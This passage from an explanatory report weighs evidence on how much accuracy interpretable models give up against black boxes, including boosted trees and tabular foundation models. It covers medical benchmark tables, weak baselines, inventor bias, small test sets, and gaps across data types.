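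*TabTune* (2025), which introduces a software library for tabular foundation models, reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN, one such model, and 0.828 for XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, on 49 classification datasets. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047.

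The lead does not extend to every medical table. These are some of the scores in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), from October, where higher is better:

| Data | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.995 ± 0.005 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.981 ± 0.001 | 0.979 ± 0.001 |
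| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 |

TabPFN-3 was ahead on the first three, but by less than the margins of error. XGBoost was ahead on the two collections of intensive care records by about 0.03, several times the margins of error.

None of these three comparisons includes a score for an additive model, so the accuracy lost by choosing one has to be estimated indirectly. If additive models roughly match boosted trees, and foundation models beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 points on small tables, then additive models probably trail the best available system by a few points on those tables. The gap may be smaller on large intensive care tables. In the 2020 comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, unrestricted boosted trees beat additive ones by only 0.009 in AUC at predicting intensive care deaths. But this estimate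 combines averages from different datasets, and the gap on any particular table could be zero or much larger.

### Data from elsewhere

There is much less evidence on the third gap. TabArena deliberately leaves out data whose patterns shift over time or between groups. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 216 datasets, included tests on data that differed from the training data. But all 16 of its methods were interpretable, so it can't show whether black boxes perform better or worse on such data. The study of TabPFN on 49 datasets also altered the data in eight ways, for instance by planting misleading cases. TabPFN kept a higher average than XGBoost in all eight conditions, though in one the interval for the difference included zero. These artificial changes are a poor substitute for testing on another hospital's patients, and the study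 included no interpretable model for comparison.

IAIA-BL and the black-box model it was compared with both lost much of their accuracy on margins at outside hospitals. An interpretable model might do better on new data because a person can remove a pattern that holds only in one hospital, but somebody has to recognise the pattern first.

### Weak baselines and interested testers

Weak baselines are the most common reason to distrust a reported accuracy gap. A black box with default settings may lose to an additive model whose developers spent weeks tuning it. Sometimes the interpretable model is the weak baseline. Rudin asks whether it is fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Testing an additive model without its pairwise interaction terms can also put it at a disadvantage.

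*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses a fairer procedure called nested cross-validation. It divides the data into five parts and holds one back as a test set. It then splits the remaining data into three and uses only that data to choose each model's settings. After a final round of training, it scores each model on the held-back part, and it repeats the process until every part has served as the test set. This way, no test case can influence the settings of the model it tests. The paper tunes the new model's rivals, including XGBoost and EBM, in the same way.

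Even so, the people who run such a test usually invented one of the models being tested. Billa and colleagues warn that this can bias results unintentionally, for example through the choice of datasets. The main comparisons for ProtoPNet, B-cos networks and MEDIC were all published by their inventors. This can matter a lot, as the advantage that the inventors of KANs reported largely disappeared when Yu and colleagues compared models using the same amount of computation.

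After allowing for dataset size, field and year, Doohan and colleagues found that 97% of the remaining variation in AUC results lay between papers rather than within them. This suggests that results depend heavily on who does the testing. Some of the variation arises because datasets in the same paper tend to resemble one another, but undisclosed choices about data preparation and tuning probably contribute too. Many papers reported too little to separate these causes. Tests by the developers of a new model are therefore less useful evidence than those by Billa and colleagues, who tested only existing methods.

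The study by Billa and colleagues also shows that a single ranking of interpretable methods can mislead. EBM and symbolic regression were consistently the best interpretable methods for predicting a number. For choosing between two classes, no stable order emerged, and the properties of a dataset gave little indication of which method would do best. A team that wants an accurate interpretable classifier may therefore have to try several methods, and those designed to produce very sparse models took much longer to train.

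### Small and unsuitable test sets

With a small test set, a reported gap may be pure chance. If a model gets 85 of 100 test cases right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about

$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} = 0.85 \pm 0.07$$

so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. With 1,000 cases the interval is about 2 points either way, and with 10,000 it is 0.7.

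Testing both models on the same cases helps, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that among 100 patients, only the black box is right about six and only the interpretable model is right about three. The black box is 3 points more accurate, but a six-to-three split could easily be chance, like getting six heads in nine coin tosses (p ≈ 0.5). With 1,000 patients and a split of 60 to 30, the same 3 points would be convincing (p ≈ 0.002). "No significant difference" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the gap is zero. MEDIC's results on kidney disease, for example, come from 158 patients.

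The datasets themselves can be unsuitable. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected the others for reasons such as duplication, artificial data, leaked outcomes or very small size. Their minimum of 500 training cases would exclude two of MEDIC's three datasets. Some datasets had the same name in different benchmarks but different columns or a different outcome to predict, so scores from two papers may not be comparable.

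### The gap by type of data

For images, formulas and language, the evidence comes mostly from the designs' own developers. The table combines it with the evidence on tables.

| Data | Direction of the gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Near zero against small networks and often against boosted trees; probably a few points behind foundation models on small tables | Strong for small networks, moderate for boosted trees, indirect for foundation models |
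| Images | Usually favours the black box, by anything from almost nothing to ten points or more, depending on the design and backbone | Moderate: many designs and some large test sets, but few independent comparisons |
| Formulas | Favours the interpretable network when a short formula produced the data; small and in either direction on real measurements | Moderate on artificial data, weak on real data |
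| Language | Favours the black box; sparse models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for similar ability | Weak: small models and the developers' own estimates |
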